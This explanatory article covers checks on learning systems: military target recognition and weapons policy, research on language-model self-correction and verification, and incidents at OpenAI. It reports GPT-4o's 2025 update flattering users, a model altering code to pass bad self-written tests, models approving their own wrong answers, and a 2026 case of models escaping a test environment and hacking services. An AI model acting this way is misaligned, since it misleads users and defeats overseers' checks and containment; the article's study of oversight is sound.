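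Engineers revised the software on the ground, and the agents did not learn in flight. The engineers changed more than 100,000 lines over 21 test flights. They could work that fast partly because a bad version could not easily crash the aircraft. But 21 flights are too few to show that the agents themselves are safe. Even if no safety pilot had intervened on any of them, the true intervention rate could plausibly be as high as 13% of flights.

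### Where nobody can measure the safe region

All these monitors rely on a quantity that sensors can measure, such as the distance to a wall or to the ground. Software that recognises targets or analyses intelligence has no such quantity; no sensor measures, for example, how close a model is to mistaking a truck for a missile launcher.

In December 2021 the news site Defense One reported an example from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The Air Force had trained an experimental model to find a single missile in images that a sensor took at an angle. It then tested the model on finding several missiles in images from a different sensor, which pointed almost straight down. Simpson said the model was right perhaps 25% of the time, while its confidence was about 90%. He called the model "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

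An analyst who trusted that confidence would expect 10 errors in every 100 detections and get 75. Handing over to a person whenever confidence fell below 80% would not have helped, because the confidence was itself wrong, like the reading from the thermostat's bad thermometer.

Two partial checks are possible. Software could measure the sensor's angle and refuse to run the model at angles where it hasn't been tested. This would have caught Simpson's case without any labels, but not a decoy photographed from a familiar angle. Analysts could also check a random sample of 20 detections. A model that was right 90% of the time would make eight or more errors in fewer than one in a thousand such samples. Simpson's model would have made about 15. But in a war, analysts may need weeks to learn what was really in a picture, and sometimes they never find out.

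A safe fallback is also harder to define for a recognition model than for a vehicle near a wall, where braking is nearly always safe. If the model stops working, holding fire protects civilians who might have been misidentified but may leave a real launcher free to attack. Handing the images to human analysts helps only if enough analysts are available.

### The American rule on weapons that learn

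Where no monitor can guarantee safety during use, every new version can instead be tested before use. The American rule is in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. If an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon changes after its operational testing, including when machine learning changes how it operates, the military has to test it again to make sure that the change has not weakened its safety features.

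The directive has no equivalent of the pre-approved changes that the FDA allows for medical devices. A weapon that retrained itself every night would need new tests after each retraining, so in practice the rule favours models that stay fixed in the field and receive occasional, tested updates. This prevents a weapon from learning something dangerous unnoticed, but it also means that a model can keep making the same mistakes for months after an enemy changes its camouflage.

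Retesting would not necessarily have exposed the problem Simpson described, because the images had changed while the model stayed the same. The directive does require realistic testing under the conditions in which commanders expect to use a weapon. Such testing would have revealed the error if the testers had thought of the new angle. But the directive covers weapons, and it probably does not cover software that only helps analysts interpret intelligence.

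The 2023 version was apparently still in force in early 2026. Because it is Pentagon policy rather than law, the department can change it without a vote in Congress. However, a law passed in December 2023 requires the defence secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any change. The deputy secretary can waive the directive's senior-level review of new autonomous weapons when there is an urgent military need.

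## Language models that check their own work

Having the Air Force's overconfident missile-finding model check its own detections would have been a poor safeguard, because the same training would have produced both the detection and the check. People still do much the same with large language models, the text-generating software behind products like ChatGPT, when they ask for an answer and then ask the model to check it.

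A revision of this kind leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model can make the same mistake in the next conversation. A developer can also change the model by retraining it on users' feedback. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, did this in April 2025 and had to withdraw the retrained model within days.

### Answer, critique and revision

The usual loop has three steps:

1. The model answers a question.
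2. It gets its own answer back, with an instruction to review it and report any problems.
3. It answers the question again, with the critique in front of it.

The loop can run several times. Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside input, such as a search result, a test result or a human comment.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran the loop on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions. The last column shows the results when they used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right.

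| Model and test | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Some earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but they had used the answer key to keep the models from revising correct answers. Without the key, the models could not tell which answers to leave alone. GPT-4 was tested without the key on only 200 questions per test, so its small drop on the common-sense test could be due to chance, but GPT-3.5's much larger drop could not.

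### When a second look helps

These models are now old, and more recent results are mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models and split the effect of revision into two rates. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, then

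change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × recovery rate − *a* × harm rate.

With a recovery rate of 30% and a harm rate of 10%, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 12 points and loses 6, ending at 66%. A model that starts at 90% gains 3 points and loses 9, ending at 84%. The same procedure lowers the stronger model's accuracy because that model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose.

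In one of Zhang's tests, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered 89% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions. When asked to revise its answers, it fixed 35% of its errors and spoiled only 5.4% of its correct answers. Because it had started with far more correct answers than errors, it spoiled 159 answers and fixed 122. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang tried five wordings of the request on the reading questions. All of them lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least.

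Repeated self-correction can make a model's answers worse, because each round is another chance to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. For example, a checker that wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers per round, independently each time, will have rejected 41% of them at least once after five rounds. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that most models judged their own answers correctly 60% to 80% of the time, yet over several rounds they mostly spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones.

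Revision works much better when answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes a logic puzzle in which the model must make a list of conditions true, such as "A or B", "C or not A" and "not B or not C". Setting A and C to true and B to false satisfies all three, and anyone can confirm that in seconds, but finding a solution to a long list can take an enormous search. The table shows the results for one of the study's five models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, as shares of all questions.

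| Task | Right at first | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% | 93.6% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% | 34.5% |
| Expert exam questions | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |

On the exam questions, the model abandoned more than three-quarters of its correct answers, so its second attempt looks more like another guess than a correction. But across all five models, revision raised the average score on every test Stav and colleagues used, so the blanket claim that language models cannot correct themselves no longer holds.

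Zhang also tested a gate, a small program that determines from the first answer whether to request a revision. For one model on the reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% with the gate. For another model on cause-and-effect questions, the gate blocked the useful revisions, and accuracy stayed at 56.1% when it could have reached 83.7%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory.

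### Missing one's own errors

A model that fails to fix an error may not know the right answer, or it may know it and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version the user's message contained the error, and in the other it appeared as the start of the model's own reply. Tsui then calculated

blind spot = 1 − accuracy when the error is the model's/accuracy when it is the user's.

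A model that recovers from 80 of 100 errors in users' messages but only 28 of 100 in its own replies has a blind spot of 65%, because its recovery rate is 65% lower for its own errors. The average blind spot across 14 models was 64.5%. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Ordinary example conversations rarely contain words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a change of mind, while the examples used to train reasoning models contain many. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors cut the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3%.

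Presenting errors as a user's helps models catch planted errors, but not most of the errors that models really make. When Tsui presented real errors this way, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they lack the knowledge to recognize the rest.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, also planted errors but concluded, more hopefully, that models often detect and correct errors in their own reasoning. The two findings are compatible, because a model with a blind spot of 64.5% still fixes about a third as many errors in its own text as in a user's.

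Some evidence suggests that stronger models have the same weakness. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that, on very hard mathematics, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at spotting errors in its own solutions than in other models'. This may be partly because strong models make subtler errors, which are harder for any checker to catch.

### Training a model to check

A model that gets better at answering does not automatically get better at checking its answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of small models on mathematics. They rewarded one group for correct answers and the other only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right. A program used an answer key to determine which answers were right. Half of the answers in each batch were wrong, so a model could not score well by approving everything.

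Before training, the smallest model judged another model's solutions correctly about 46% of the time. Training it to solve problems left that figure unchanged, while training it to check solutions raised it to 62%. For the largest model, the two kinds of training gave nearly the same result, 68.8% and 69.5%, so the advantage of training to check may shrink as models get larger. The models trained only to check also solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them, and the largest did so with about a quarter as much text.

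Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, wanted a checker that explains what is wrong with a solution. A model can often find the flaw if it can compare the solution with a correct one, so they had the model write critiques with the correct solution visible, then trained it to write similar critiques without seeing it. The table shows how often an eight-billion-parameter model solved science questions that it had rarely or never solved before.

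| Checking method | Hard questions | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Untrained self-check | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| Trained checker | 42.4% | 21.0% |

A model about 30 times larger, without a checker, solved 23.6% and 8.0%. In the team's mathematics tests, an untrained checker gave the solutions higher scores each round while their accuracy barely changed, so an operator who watched only the scores would have thought the loop was working.

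Both methods need training problems with known answers. Mathematics and science have plenty of these, but it is harder to see where known answers would come from for a question like whether a family deserves an exception to a rule.

### Tests and tools

Programmers can also get feedback by running their code. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) gave small models different kinds of feedback on programs that had failed. Showing a model its faulty program again gave it no new information about the program. The useful feedback came from the specific failures that appeared when the program ran on tests.

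How much tests help a model fix code depends on who wrote them. In *ExecCritic* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 fixed 81.5% of a set of real software bugs without tests, 85.7% with model-written tests, and 89.7% with the benchmark's own tests. On a harder set, model-written tests added 0.7 percentage points, while the benchmark's added 11.8. A weaker model, Qwen, fixed 61.2% of bugs without tests. That fell to 57.3% with its own tests, because it changed its code to satisfy bad ones, and rose to 65.3% with tests written by GPT-5.6.

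A test consists of an input and the output that the program should give. *Coding Triangle* (2025) shows that most problems with model-written tests come from the expected outputs. The models' programs had pass rates up to 40% higher on tests the models wrote entirely than on the real tests, but at most 5% higher when the models chose only the inputs and a correct program supplied the outputs.

#### When the check repeats the mistake

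A town offers families €100 a month "for each child after the first" and asks a model to write a program that calculates the payment. The model misreads the rule as €100 for every child, so the program gives a family with three children €300 instead of €200. When the town asks the model to test the program, the model writes a test that uses €300 as the correct payment for that family, and the program passes.

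More tests from the same model would also pass, because the misreading affects all of them. A single old case file showing that a clerk paid such a family €200 would reveal the error.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in engineering software where the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property and used the misinterpretation in both its program and its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

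Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 answers, and a checker catches 80% of the errors that it does not share. In the second row of the table, the checker shares 70 of the 100 errors and never catches those, so it catches only 24 errors in total.

| | Errors after no check | After one check | After two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| 70 shared errors | 100 | 76 | 71 |

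With shared errors, the second check removes only five more, although it costs as much as the first.

Using a different company's model as the checker is better, but the two models will still often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Pairing the two best models may therefore provide a less independent check than pairing a good model with a mediocre one, though the mediocre one will also miss more errors.

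### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The other kind of correction, in which a developer retrains the model, went wrong at OpenAI because of a faulty signal. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's staff trained, tested and released each new version, and the model did not learn from users on its own.

Part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and brought in newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

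Adding users' ratings to a model's training signal can teach it to flatter users, even if nobody intends that. In a made-up example, a user announces a plan to quit a job and open a restaurant. An honest reply asks about savings, and scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings. A flattering reply praises the user's courage, and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

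OpenAI initially judged that the changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. In its first and shorter report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is another form of label delay. A user who asks about opening a restaurant can press thumbs-up within seconds, but it may take a year to learn whether the restaurant was a good idea.

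#### Why the tests missed it

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard test sets on the new version, and the results generally looked good. In a form of canary test, it also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences and usage. A model trained to please users was likely to do well on all of them, so the trial had the same flaw as the training signal.

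The best warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025), but the company had no pre-release test for it, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI relied on the numbers rather than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

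#### The rollback

OpenAI started releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

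The recovery was quick, partly because the old version still worked acceptably and the instructions could be changed within hours while the rollback was being prepared. But the rollback only changed future answers, and neither report mentions an attempt to contact people who had already acted on bad advice. The reports also give no figures for how much more the new version flattered users or how many conversations it affected.

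OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, such as flattery and deception, as grounds to block a release, even if user trials looked good.
- It would test for flattery before each release.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some versions early.
- It would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it used feedback.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limits.

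The first promise matters most, because a test for flattery will not catch the next unexpected fault. It is also the hardest to keep, because testers will often feel that something is slightly off, and each time the company will have to decide whether to hold back a version that its users like.

### Checking answers in medicine and law

Hospitals and public offices that use language models have reason to want automatic checks, because staff can't read everything, but tests suggest caution. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, gave six models questions about medical images and then asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct. On average, the models approved 71.0% of their wrong answers. All six were more likely to approve their own wrong answers than another model's, although they weren't told which model had written each answer.

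Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem from scratch did not help much, because it made the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. When the researchers let the models check and revise their answers over five rounds, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong but approved, and at most 5.9% ended up corrected.

Asking the model a narrower question worked better. If, for example, the first answer puts a shadow in the left lung and a fresh attempt puts it in the right, the researchers ask the model only which side the shadow is on, without showing it either answer. These checks used no outside information and caught 23.9% of the wrong approvals, but they also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. Most of the wrong approvals still remained. The six models were small, and larger ones may do better.

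Asking many models and taking the majority answer is another common safeguard. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested it on legal questions. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the vote often confirmed a shared error. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 random guessers would do about as well if each question had four options.

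Both studies used test questions, so they do not show how often such errors reach a patient or a citizen. Banks have little official help with the same problem because American supervisors left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance on models.

### OpenAI's training pause in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune (2026). People outside the system carried out the recovery. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Staff isolated risky training work from the internet and extended monitoring. On-call staff are now expected to stop the work if an alarm signals a serious breach and they cannot determine within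 30 minutes whether it is false. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).
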